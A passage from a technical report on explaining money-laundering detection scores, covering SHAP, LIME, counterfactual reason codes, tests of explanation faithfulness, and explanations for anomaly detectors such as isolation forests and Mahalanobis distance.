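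TreeSHAP often divides the log-odds, rather than the probability, among the features, as it does at OCBC. A contribution of +1.0 then raises a probability of 5% to about 12.5%, but a probability of 50% to about 73%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that explanations fitted to log-odds are further removed from the model's final decision than explanations of probabilities. A bank that prints log-odds contributions beside a probability should not let analysts read them as percentage points.

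*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which works with any type of model because it needs only the model's outputs. LIME builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates an opaque one, but only for cases similar to the one being explained. For the shop, the software would make thousands of slightly altered copies of the shop's data, with less cash in one and fewer round amounts in another, and get the detector's score for each. It would then fit a short linear model to those scores, counting the copies most like the shop more heavily. The weights of this linear model serve as the reasons.

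Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the detector, π measures how close each copy is to the shop, L is the weighted error of g in imitating f, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The user has to decide how quickly π falls with distance and how many features g may use. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values, so its contributions may not add up to the score. They also derived settings that do, and called the result Kernel SHAP.

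If the detector's behaviour is very irregular even near the shop, no short linear model will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. For boosted trees, TreeSHAP seems the better choice, since it needs no random copies and its contributions, added to a baseline value, equal the model's output. Neither advantage proves that the reasons match what the model computed, so a bank has to test that separately.

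### Feature families and the analyst's screen

When a model has hundreds of features, even an exact list of their contributions is too long to read. Because the contributions are additive, a bank can sum them within the plain-language groups that the Dutch Banking Association suggests and calls "feature families", then show one total for each family. Some banks already use these families, and they can also build dashboards that show how often each one appears in alerts or leads to a SAR.

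The association's 2026 white paper includes a sample display for a customer with a score of 0.97:

| Feature group | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Total cash credit last 3 months | 80% |
| Round amounts last month | 15% |
| Total cash debit last month | 3% |

An analyst can read this at a glance and knows to start with the cash deposits. But the line only names the measurement, "total cash credit", without giving the amount or showing whether it was high or low. The display also has no baseline. In this format, the three-feature example would show 57% for the cash, 33% for the round amounts and 10% for the new account.

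The percentages become ambiguous when some features lower the score. If cash contributes +2.0, round amounts +0.4 and a long account history −0.4, then cash makes up 100% of the net total, 83% of the contributions that raise the score, or 71% of all contributions regardless of sign. The sample does not specify which of these percentages it shows. A bank can avoid this by printing the contributions with their plus and minus signs instead of percentages.

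Feature families used for reason codes need clear boundaries. Zhang and colleagues sort OCBC's 280 features into five groups whose counts add up to 378, because some features belong to several groups. The overlap is harmless in a description of the model, but a bank that summed contributions by group would count some of them more than once. One group, transaction patterns, contains 263 features, so an analyst would learn almost nothing from it as a reason code.

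*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) proposes a more concrete format, which gives the category of the main feature and then a sentence with figures, such as a payment of $842 being 5.2 times the account's seven-day average of $162. The sentence is a good model because an analyst can check it in seconds. The proposal also attaches a category of suspicious activity from the SAR form, in this example one covering structuring and money laundering. This goes too far, because a payment can be five times the average for many innocent reasons, and no attribution method establishes what the customer was doing.

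A screen for the shop could combine additivity with figures and supporting records:

| Line on the screen | Contribution | Records the analyst can open |
|---|---|---|
| Average for retail customers | 0.05 | Definition of the comparison group |
| Cash deposits tripled to $60,000 a month | +0.425 | Monthly totals and individual deposits |
| Every deposit was exactly $3,000 | +0.250 | The same deposits, with dates |
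| Account opened last autumn | +0.075 | Account-opening file |
| Score | 0.80 | Model version and date |

Below the table, a note could say that much of the score comes from the high cash and the round amounts occurring together.

### Common faults in reason codes

The first versions of OCBC's system showed analysts charts of features with technical names such as `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum`, and analysts took a long time to interpret them. OCBC now uses a language model to describe the ten largest feature contributions in prose. For example, it describes this feature as a sudden spike in incoming money relative to the account's longer-term level.

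The language model makes mistakes of its own. When Zhang and colleagues compared three models on 20 confirmed mule cases, common errors included inflating contributions, occasionally tenfold, and misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. In one of their published examples, the language model wrote that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggested that someone may be misusing established accounts. The detector relies heavily on the customer's age, so the language model may well have mistaken the customer's age for the account's. Writing and approving one fixed phrase for each of 280 features would take a few days and prevent this kind of error, though the result would read less smoothly.

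**Correlated features.** Suppose the bank adds a second cash feature to the three-feature model, and it carries exactly the same information as the first. The score stays at 0.80, but the Shapley values change to 0.175 for each cash feature, 0.308 for the round amounts and 0.092 for the new account. The round amounts now top the list, although nothing about the shop has changed.

Grouping the two cash features gives 0.35, which makes cash the top reason again but is still less than the original 0.425. To get 0.425, the bank has to treat them as a single feature from the start of the calculation. Correlation also causes problems when software fills in an unknown feature with values from other customers, a common shortcut that assumes the features are independent. The software may create a customer who deposited $60,000 in the past month but only $8,000 in the past three months, and the model's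 score for this impossible customer then affects the reasons.

Analysts who have to look for an innocent explanation would benefit from seeing which features make a customer look safer, such as regular payments to government agencies, an example from the Dutch white paper. OCBC selects the ten largest contributions in either direction but instructs the language model to identify red flags, and both published examples list only grounds for concern. A short, separate list of the factors that lowered the score would correct this, and if there were none, the screen could show that.

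A cut-off can also remove many small contributions that matter together. Across OCBC's test customers, the 15 most influential features account for only about 46% of the total size of all contributions. A list of ten may leave out a large part of a typical score, so the screen should include a line for "all other features".

*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) applied SHAP to a model of cryptocurrency transactions and found that the leading features included the value, the year and the day of the week. The paper argues that such lists miss the relationships that make payments suspicious, such as one account sending money to many others. This criticism helps the case for the paper's own method, which traces paths between transactions, but an investigator would struggle to use "day of the week" as a reason.

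Attaching the transactions behind each feature helps but may not be enough. The three-feature model does not use outgoing transfers, so no reason code could refer to the payments that made the analyst escalate the shop's alert. The screen should also show recent transfers, in a separate panel so that she doesn't mistake them for inputs to the model.

### "No alert if…"

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several ways to explain a score besides attribution, including counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have led to a different result. One counterfactual from the scorecard is that the shop would not have triggered an alert without the round amounts. With an opaque model, the bank has to alter the shop's data and run the model again to find one.

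Counterfactuals can highlight reasons that attribution makes look minor. Suppose the three-feature model raises alerts at 0.70. Attribution gives the new account only 0.075 out of 0.75, but customers with the same cash and round amounts average 0.65 when the account's age is unknown. That average includes new accounts, which score 0.80, so older ones must average less than 0.65. "No alert if the account had been several years old" would therefore be true for a typical older account. The analyst can see from this that the shop only just crossed the threshold, but it gives her no grounds for suspicion.

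An alert usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the smallest change is often the least useful. For an alert on a shop, "No alert if monthly cash had been $58,900" might be accurate, but it wouldn't help an investigator understand the business. Some changes are also impossible, such as reducing last month's cash while leaving the three-month total as it was. A bank would need to limit the search to changes that make sense.

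A launderer would learn from the same sentence how much cash he can deposit without triggering an alert. Jensen and Iosifidis note that launderers may already split large sums because of the public $10,000 reporting limit. A bank that gave customers counterfactuals for its own model would reveal similar limits for many kinds of behaviour, which is a good reason not to do so. Staff also need to be careful when they contact a customer about an alert, since asking the shopkeeper why he always deposits exactly $3,000 shows him what to change.

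Employees can leak or misuse explanations too. Kuiper and colleagues describe a Dutch bank that used a model to mark mortgages with traffic-light colours and, to prevent gaming, withheld the details from the staff who handled them. Such secrecy would be harder to justify in an investigation unit, where analysts need the reasons to do their jobs. A reasonable compromise is to show analysts the attributions and transactions but reserve exact counterfactuals for the people who test the model. The bank can also log who opens which explanations.

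### Keeping the record

If the shop comes up again in three years, an investigator may want to know why the model first flagged it. By then the bank will probably have retrained the model, so reasons generated for the old account with the current version would explain a different score. If the first alert led to a SAR, the reasons shown to the analyst may also be part of the supporting documentation that an American bank has to keep.

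Besides the model's version number, the bank needs to save the feature values as they stood that day, the comparison group, the alert threshold, the full set of contributions, and the rules that grouped features into families and turned them into phrases. With all of these, TreeSHAP should reproduce its original figures.

LIME may give different reasons for the same alert when it is run again, because it draws its altered copies of the data at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A language model may also phrase the same reasons differently the next time. The bank should therefore save the exact text and figures that appeared on the screen, along with what it needs to recalculate them. Otherwise, the file could show the investigator plausible reasons that the original analyst never saw.

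## Testing whether reason codes match the model's computation

A bank has to test reason codes against the model to find out whether they are right, because they may be wrong even if the bank saved them exactly as the analyst saw them.

A reason is plausible if it makes sense to someone who knows the business. It is stable if it stays the same when the software repeats the calculation or the customer's data barely change. It is faithful if the model's output depends on it. A reason can be plausible or stable without being faithful, but people tend to take both qualities as signs of faithfulness because they are easier to notice.

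Suppose a monitoring product printed "high cash deposits" on every alert. This reason would be stable, and plausible for the corner shop, but it would be unfaithful whenever the score came from something else. Conversely, the money-mule detector at OCBC, a Singapore bank, gives a lot of weight to customers' age, so "customer is 61" can be a faithful reason that no investigator finds sensible. Faithful reasons can also be unstable. If a model treats accounts differently once they are a year old, the reasons for the shop's score should change when its account reaches that age, because the calculation has changed.

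Most research on fraud models has not tested whether reason codes match the model's computation. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) cites a review which found that over 80% of papers on explainable fraud detection used the model's predictive performance as a substitute for judging its explanations. But a model can predict fraud very well even when the reasons given for its scores are wrong.

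### Models built to hide their reasons

LIME and Kernel SHAP explain a model's decision by having the model score many altered copies of the case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a model's builder can exploit this. The altered copies often look unlike any real case, so software can learn to detect them. The researchers built models that decided real cases on one basis and altered copies on another.

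The data covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Each model was meant to rely entirely on race or, for the loan applicants, sex when it handled real cases, but it switched to a harmless feature on altered copies of them. The table shows how often each explanation method stopped naming race or sex as the main reason.

| Data | LIME misled | Kernel SHAP misled |
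|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

Kernel SHAP was somewhat harder to deceive when the models switched to two harmless features instead of one, and the deception worked for 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. On real cases, the models built to deceive Kernel SHAP agreed with the openly discriminatory ones only 75% to 91% of the time, whereas the models built to deceive LIME agreed with them every time.

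A bank may buy a detector from a vendor that lets it score customers but not inspect the model. The bank then could not use these methods to rule out that the detector scores people by nationality. A bank that holds the model can use TreeSHAP, which works from the structure of the trees, and can check whether anything besides the trees affects the score. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against models built to fool these methods, but a contract that gives the bank's validators access to the model seems more dependable.

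Reasons can be wrong in a similar way, even without deception, if an explanation method relies on impossible customers, such as one with more cash in the past month than in the past three months. The training data contains no such customers, so the model's scores for them are arbitrary.

### When two methods give different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees judged disagreement mainly by which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

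The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

If LIME and SHAP each give five reasons for the shop's score and three are the same, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions of this measure count a shared feature only if it has the same rank or sign in both lists.

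Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the German loan data, which have 20 features instead of seven, so it could be worse still for a detector with hundreds of features. However, four of the six methods do not work on trees, so a bank using boosted trees has fewer methods that could conflict. Uddin and Aziz found that even two versions of SHAP can differ, with a correlation of only 0.49 between their rankings for the same card-fraud neural network.

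Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, participants cited the method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third (32%) they said that one explanation matched intuition better. A compliance team could easily choose the method whose reasons sound most like money laundering. Its reason codes would then look right whether or not the model used the factors they name.

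Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

A disagreement between LIME and SHAP does not prove that either is wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose the shop's score rises steeply with cash up to $40,000 a month and then levels off. LIME describes how the score changes near the shop's $60,000, so it may correctly give cash almost no weight. SHAP compares the shop's score with the average customer's, and may correctly attribute most of the difference to cash.

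Agreement between explanation methods also doesn't prove that the reasons are faithful, since Slack and colleagues deceived both methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This might spare analysts some confusion, but a bank that trains its model this way can no longer treat agreement as independent evidence.

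### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" is the paper's term for additive, meaning that the contributions and the baseline sum to the score. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, it gives each feature the contribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties.

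People often use such contributions to infer how the score would change if an input changed, which Bilodeau and colleagues show is unsafe. Even if cash contributed a lot to the shop's score, more cash might not raise it further, and changing the cash might affect the score even if cash contributed nothing.

Suppose two models use only monthly cash. Both give the shop a score of 0.80 at $60,000 and other customers an average score of 0.05, so SHAP attributes 0.75 to cash in both. In the first model, the score keeps rising above $60,000. In the second, it falls because the customers with the most cash are supermarkets that the bank has never reported. The reason codes are identical, so an analyst can't use them to tell whether another $5,000 would raise or lower the score.

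A third model might match the first exactly for amounts near $60,000 but give other customers an average score of 0.70. Cash would then contribute only 0.10, even though both models score the shop and any similar business the same.

The theorem holds because a complete attribution depends on how the model scores the comparison group as well as the customer. A flexible model can behave in one way near the customer and in almost any way elsewhere. For any behaviour near the shop, there is therefore a model that behaves that way and still gives cash whatever contribution one likes, because its scores for distant customers can make up the difference. It follows that any rule for inferring the behaviour from the contribution satisfies

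specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among all the models under consideration. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

Real models, including a bank's detector, may not be the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment, while LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. They did not test boosted trees, and the theorem's formal conditions fit neural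 networks better. But trees can easily produce the three cash models above, so a bank should not assume that its detector avoids the problem.

The theorem does not affect linear models such as the scorecard, where attributions answer these questions correctly. With other models, SHAP still divides the difference between a score and the average among the features, as designed. For very small changes to a feature, the model's slope at the customer's data is enough, but a tree-based score moves in steps, so it has no useful slope.

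For larger changes, the bank can alter the customer's data and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a suitably smooth model with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. Testing a single feature is easier in a tree-based model. If only cash changes, the score can change only at the amounts where some tree tests cash. The bank can list those amounts, score the shop once in each interval between them, and learn exactly how the shop's score depends on cash.

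### Unrealistic customers or credit for unused features

To calculate an attribution, the software has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown. It can choose these values without regard to the known features, which breaks the correlations between features and produces the impossible customers described above. Or it can use only values that occur among customers who share the known features. This preserves the correlations and makes every customer realistic, but features that the model does not use can receive credit.

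Suppose a model gives a score of 0.80 to every customer with high cash deposits and 0.10 to everyone else, and does not use the age of the account. One customer in ten has high cash deposits, so the average score is 0.17. Among customers with new accounts, four in ten have high cash deposits, so their average is 0.38. The shop has both high cash deposits and a new account, and scores 0.80.

If the software keeps the correlation, learning that the account is new raises the expected score from 0.17 to 0.38. Once the cash is known, the account's age adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

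(0.21 + 0) / 2 = 0.105.

Cash gets the remaining 0.525. The analyst would read that the new account raised the score, although an old account with the same deposits would have scored the same. If the software breaks the correlation, cash correctly gets all of the 0.63. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two works showing that the version of SHAP that keeps correlations can give large contributions to irrelevant features.

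If the software kept correlations between features, a reason code could name nationality just because it correlates with a feature the model uses, and a validator might wrongly conclude that the model discriminates. Breaking the correlations is a better way to find out what the model computes, and changing closely related features together limits the unrealistic combinations this creates. For example, the past month's cash and the past three months' cash should come from the same replacement customer. The standard version of TreeSHAP only partly breaks the correlations, because its branch weights retain some of those in the training data.

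Correlation also creates a conflict between stability and faithfulness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (carry nearly the same information). For example, if a bank has two nearly identical measures of cash, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and the next run an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A ranking that stays the same across both runs must be wrong about at least one of the models. The bank can avoid this conflict by reporting both measures as a single family and not ranking them against each other.

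### A procedure for testing reason codes

The most direct test of a reason code is to change the feature it names and score the customer again. For the three-feature model of the shop, the table compares each feature's contribution with the average score after replacing that feature's value with other customers' values.

| Reason | Contribution | Score after replacement | Fall from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
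| Cash deposits tripled | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Round amounts | 0.250 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| New account | 0.075 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The order is the same in both columns, which supports the reason codes. The sizes need not match. The falls add up to 1.25, more than the total difference of 0.75, because the cash and the round amounts interact, and the score drops sharply when either is missing. These falls are also part of the Shapley calculation, so some of the agreement is automatic. A stricter test would take the replacement values from real corner shops that the bank has investigated and cleared.

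This test can wrongly fail a faithful reason if another feature carries the same information. If the bank replaces the past month's cash total but leaves the three-month total unchanged, the score may hardly move even though the model relies heavily on cash. Replacing all the related features together prevents this, but only if the bank knows which ones are related.

The bank also needs a baseline for the falls in the score. It can replace the same number of randomly chosen features, repeat this many times for several hundred alerts, and check that replacing the named reasons produces much larger falls. This test is easy to pass when most of the model's features barely affect the score. A harder test uses the features that matter most across all customers as the baseline. If the reason codes for individual alerts do no better than this fixed list, the analyst learns little from them about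 the particular customer. Both tests measure the reasons as a group, so they can miss one false reason listed with two true ones.

Next, the bank can recalculate the reasons with new random seeds and fresh samples from the same comparison group. If the top reasons change, the ones the analyst saw were partly due to chance. If they change only when the bank switches to a different comparison group, both sets of reasons may be correct, and the screen has to show which group the bank used. Retraining the model with a new seed tests something different, because the new model may actually use other features.

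Explanations can be consistent across samples and still be wrong, a problem illustrated by Uddin and Aziz's study. They ranked the features of several card-fraud models by SHAP on 30 samples of 200 transactions. Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.99 for boosted trees and 0.50 for a recurrent neural network, which processes data in sequence. They concluded that the trees' explanations were suitable for regulatory documentation.

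Uddin and Aziz's faithfulness results are less reassuring. Removing the top five features lowered the trees' AUROC by 0.19, so those features mattered. But when the model kept only those five, the trees scored 0.5000 and the neural network 0.4949 on a measure of remaining predictive power. They describe the neural network's result as near chance, and the trees' result is practically the same. One possible cause is that blanking out more than 400 features produces transactions unlike any the model has seen. The rankings also cover the model as a whole, so they are of little use for explaining a single alert.

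Some published tests cannot detect unfaithful reasons. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) adds random noise to SHAP values to protect the privacy of people in the training data. It measures faithfulness by how closely the noisy values match the original ones, so the original values score 100% even if they describe the model badly.

The last test compares explanations with a known answer planted in the data. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi and colleagues used synthetic transactions that contain laundering rings. They ran GNNExplainer, a method that finds the payments that matter most to a graph network's output, on five laundering payments from each type of ring. They then divided the number of payments in both the explanation and the ring by the number in either. GNNExplainer averaged 21.4%,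 compared with 10.5% for the network's own attention weights and 1.0% for random choices. Its score ranged from 4% for one type of ring to 48% for another.

GNNExplainer clearly beat chance, but Shahbazi and colleagues tested whether its explanations matched the crime rather than the model's computation. If the network gave a payment a high score for reasons unrelated to the ring, even a perfectly faithful explanation would miss the ring and do badly on this test. Explanations of their weaker models overlapped less with the rings. They suggest that the better model is easier to explain, but the weaker models may have used the rings less.

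A bank can avoid this ambiguity by building the rule into the model instead of the data. It could write a scoring function that takes all the detector's features as inputs but uses only tripled cash and account age, then check whether the explanation method identifies those two. Slack and colleagues likewise knew the right answer because they had built models that used only race. If the method fails on such a simple function, the bank should not trust it on the real detector. If it passes, it could still fail on a model with hundreds of interacting features, so the bank also needs to rescore real alerts.

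### When a pointer is good enough

A bank could object that this testing is unnecessary because a reason code only has to point the analyst to something worth checking. For example, she reads that cash deposits have tripled and confirms it by checking the deposits. If she escalates the alert, her report is based on those deposits and where the money went, which are facts whether or not they affected the score. On this view, a wrong code only wastes a few minutes of her time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes a similar view of explanations in general, as "signals to be used alongside other debugging, validation, and verification approaches".

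This is a good defence when an analyst investigates the whole account and reports what she finds, but it is weaker when she closes the alert. Suppose the detector also uses outgoing transfers, and the shop's score came mainly from payments to an unfamiliar company, but the reason code mentions only the cash. The analyst correctly finds that the shop's extra takings are explained by the closure of the rival across the street. She then closes the alert without checking the transfers, because the reason code didn't mention them.

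The defence also fails if the reason code names a true and relevant fact while the model relies on something the bank would not accept, such as nationality. The analyst will confirm the fact each time without discovering the problem. A validator needs to know what the model used, so facts about the account cannot replace a faithful explanation.

The defence fails completely when the model closes the alert automatically, because nobody uses the stated reason to investigate. Suppose the recorded reason for the shop's score of 12 out of 100 is its long, stable history. The history may be real, but no one has looked at the deposits. The bank can at least test whether the reason is faithful by replacing the long history with a short one and scoring the alert again. If the score stays at 12, the history is not why the model closed the alert. If the score rises above the cut-off, the reason is faithful,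 but the closure could still be wrong, and the bank will only find out if someone reviews the alert.

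## Explaining anomalies that match no known laundering method

Anomaly alerts are the hardest to justify. A high score from a supervised model means that the customer resembles people the bank once reported, but a high score from an anomaly detector means only that the customer is unlike the others. The analyst still has to explain why that difference is suspicious, which is especially hard when the pattern fits no typology (a known laundering method) that she could use to decide what to check.

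### Three ways to measure how unusual a customer is

An isolation forest counts how many random splits it takes to separate a customer from everyone else. Suppose one shop deposits $60,000 in cash a month and the others deposit between $0 and $20,000. A split at a random amount between $0 and $60,000 has a two-in-three chance of isolating that shop, while isolating a typical shop takes many splits. The score is based on the average number of splits over many trees.

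Software can explain the score by calculating Shapley values, as it does for boosted trees, or by listing the features used in the splits on the customer's path. Reading the path is quick, but the forest picks the feature for each split at random, so a feature can appear on the path without having done much to isolate the customer. A good method has to account for how many other customers each split removed.

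An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a customer's features into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the features from them. Because it learns patterns that most customers share, it rebuilds ordinary customers well and odd ones badly. The score is the total squared error,

L = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the real value of a feature and x′ᵢ the rebuilt one. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a network that compressed 18 features into three and picked out 20 high-risk firms from data on 819,990 firms in a study of Brazilian exporters.

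The autoencoder's total error is a sum over features, so the bank can see which features the network rebuilt badly, but not why. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) therefore uses SHAP to find which inputs contributed to each of the largest feature errors.

A third method measures a customer's distance from its peers, which may be its nearest neighbours in the data or a cluster formed by software. If the customer is a shop, the bank can explain the score by showing the analyst five similar shops that it has investigated and cleared, and highlighting where the customer differs. The analyst can then judge whether the comparison is fair. If the flagged shop also handles money transfers and the other five sell only groceries, that difference probably explains the alert. This seems the easiest explanation to check, but it depends heavily on the choice of peers, because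 laundering will look normal if half of them are front companies.

### Money that arrives and does not leave

Suppose a bank's small-shop customers take in an average of $40,000 a month and pay out the same, with a standard deviation of $10,000 for each. The correlation between the two amounts is 0.9, so a shop that takes in more usually pays out more. A butcher and a florist both take in $60,000, two standard deviations above average. The butcher also pays out $60,000, but the florist pays out only $20,000, two standard deviations below average.

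The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a customer is while allowing for correlations. For two features that are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have correlation ρ, its square is

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

For the butcher this is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2, and for the florist it is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80. A common cut-off is the value that 2.5% of customers would exceed if the data followed a normal distribution, which is 7.4 for two features. Only the florist triggers an alert, scoring more than ten times the cut-off, although all of their figures are equally far from average.

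Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, derive a simple formula for dividing this score among the features. With two features, the share of the first is

φ₁ = (z₁² − ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²).

The butcher's credits and debits get 2.1 each, and the florist's get 40 each. A screen showing percentages would give both customers the same explanation, 50% credits and 50% debits. Adding "high" or "low" to each reason would help, but the analyst would still have to notice that the combination matters. If she concentrates on the florist's high credits, she may put them down to the wedding season and close the alert, even though a florist with more weddings should also be buying more flowers.

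Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also calculate how much of the score comes from pairs of features. For the florist, the pair contributes 75.8 of the 80, and each feature separately contributes 2.1. They prove that combinations of three or more features add nothing to this kind of score, so a list of single features and pairs is complete.

Someone still has to explain in words what is unusual about the pair of amounts. Under the same normal distribution, a shop that takes in $60,000 a month should pay out about $58,000, and 19 in 20 such shops would be within about $9,000 of that. The florist pays out $20,000, so the reason for the alert is that it takes in about $40,000 a month more than it pays out.

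A bank can make this reason easier to see by giving the detector a feature for the relation itself, such as credits minus debits. The florist is almost nine standard deviations from average on that feature. Zhang and colleagues do something similar in OCBC's money-mule detector, a supervised model whose features include the ratio of credits to debits over several periods. With a ratio feature, the florist's reason code could be "pays out a third of what comes in".

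A simple autoencoder that compressed the two figures into one number for the level of activity would rebuild the butcher's figures almost exactly. It would rebuild the florist's as $40,000 in and $40,000 out. The errors would again be equal for both features, but the analyst could see by comparing the real figures with the rebuilt ones that the florist's credits and debits had moved in opposite directions.

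Testing the reason by replacing a feature takes more care than with the boosted-tree model. Replacing the florist's debits with the average of $40,000 lowers the score only to 21, still well above the cut-off, because paying out $40,000 is also odd for a shop that takes in $60,000. Replacing them with $58,000 lowers it to 4. A validator should therefore use a replacement value that fits the customer's other features.

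This detector would also miss the corner shop whose owner quickly sent most of his extra cash to an unfamiliar company, because his credits and debits rose together, as a busy butcher's would. Money mules also pass on what they receive, so a bank needs other features to find them.

### How accurate are the explanations?

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) tested explanation methods on synthetic data where the features that caused each anomaly were known. One test shifted individual features. The other broke the correlations between features but kept each value near normal, a subtler version of the florist's case. The table gives the chance that an explanation ranks a feature that caused the anomaly above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

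| Explanation method | Features shifted individually | Correlations broken |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Isolation forest paths | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Diop's method (better version) | 0.99 | 0.68 |

Diop's detector checks how far each customer stands out along many combinations of features, which could include credits minus debits, and uses the most revealing combinations as the explanation. Diop tested his own method and did not use bank data, so its lead over SHAP needs independent confirmation. The drop between the columns is more informative than that lead, because even Diop's method often fails when the anomaly lies in a relation between features.

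The isolation forest did badly even on individual features. On 33 real datasets, Diop also measured how quickly the score fell when he removed the features an explanation named and recovered when he restored them. Explanations from the forest's paths got 0.03 on this test, compared with 0.52 for SHAP and about zero for features chosen at random. An explanation taken from the detector's own structure is therefore not necessarily faithful, though other ways of reading the paths may do better. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed one such method as the data changed, and concluded that a bank has to monitor the fidelity of explanations separately from the detector's performance.

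*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) found a similar gap in time-series data from outside banking. Three detectors that were good at finding anomalies did little better than chance at identifying the features responsible. They did worst when only about four to twelve features were abnormal, and best when about 140 were. Banks may face the same problem if a launderer stands out on only a few of several hundred features.

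A detector can also flag the right customer for the wrong reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) found the effect widespread in popular detectors and attributed it more to the structure of the models than to the data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports the same problem across unsupervised learning generally. A detector that catches one launderer by luck may miss the next. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest combining several types of detector so that their weaknesses cancel out.

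### How often anomalies turn out to be suspicious

No bank seems to have published the share of a live anomaly detector's alerts that analysts confirm. OCBC's 89% figure comes from a supervised model aimed at one kind of crime. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (Lodhi, 2026) reports that 91% of an isolation forest's alerts were correct, but the data were synthetic.

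The closest thing to field evidence is *MonLAD* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2022), an unsupervised detector that tracks the money left in each account. People who checked its results by hand confirmed that several of the accounts it flagged belonged to real laundering agents. This shows that such a detector can find launderers, but not how many false alerts an analyst would have to read for each one.

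The Dutch Banking Association writes that anomalous behaviour "frequently turns out not to be suspicious" and that unsupervised models generally produce more false positives than supervised ones. It gives no figures, but published comparisons support this. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* tested models on synthetic transactions, allowing about one alert per 10,000. An autoencoder was the best anomaly detector and an isolation forest was of little use, but supervised models beat both. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that an isolation forest gave ordinary scores to illicit bitcoin transactions, possibly because launderers imitate average behaviour. Eddin and colleagues make the same criticism of anomaly detection in general.

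These comparisons somewhat favour supervised models, because researchers can only count laundering that someone has already labelled. The main reason to use an anomaly detector is to find methods that nobody has recognised yet, and the comparisons can't show how well it does that.

A high score is also weak evidence because some customers are always the most unusual. If 2.5% of customers score above the cut-off, a bank with a million customers, all honest, would still get 25,000 alerts. The Dutch Banking Association suggests narrowing the search, for instance to clients with substantial transaction volumes. It also recommends above-the-line sampling, in which analysts review some of the cases above the cut-off to see whether the detector is finding anything useful. If they review 50 random cases and three are reportable, the estimated yield is 6%, but the true figure could plausibly be from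 about 1% to 17%.

### From an anomaly to a decision

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* argues that a bank must be able to defend an alert by pointing to observable behaviour. Its example is an account whose hourly transaction rate rose sixfold before it paid seven new counterparties within thirty minutes. An analyst could build a similar explanation for the florist in four steps.

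1. **State the expected pattern.** Small shops that take in $60,000 a month usually pay out about $58,000.
2. **Show the departure.** The florist has paid out about $20,000 in each of the past three months, and the balance has grown by $120,000. The analyst attaches the statements.
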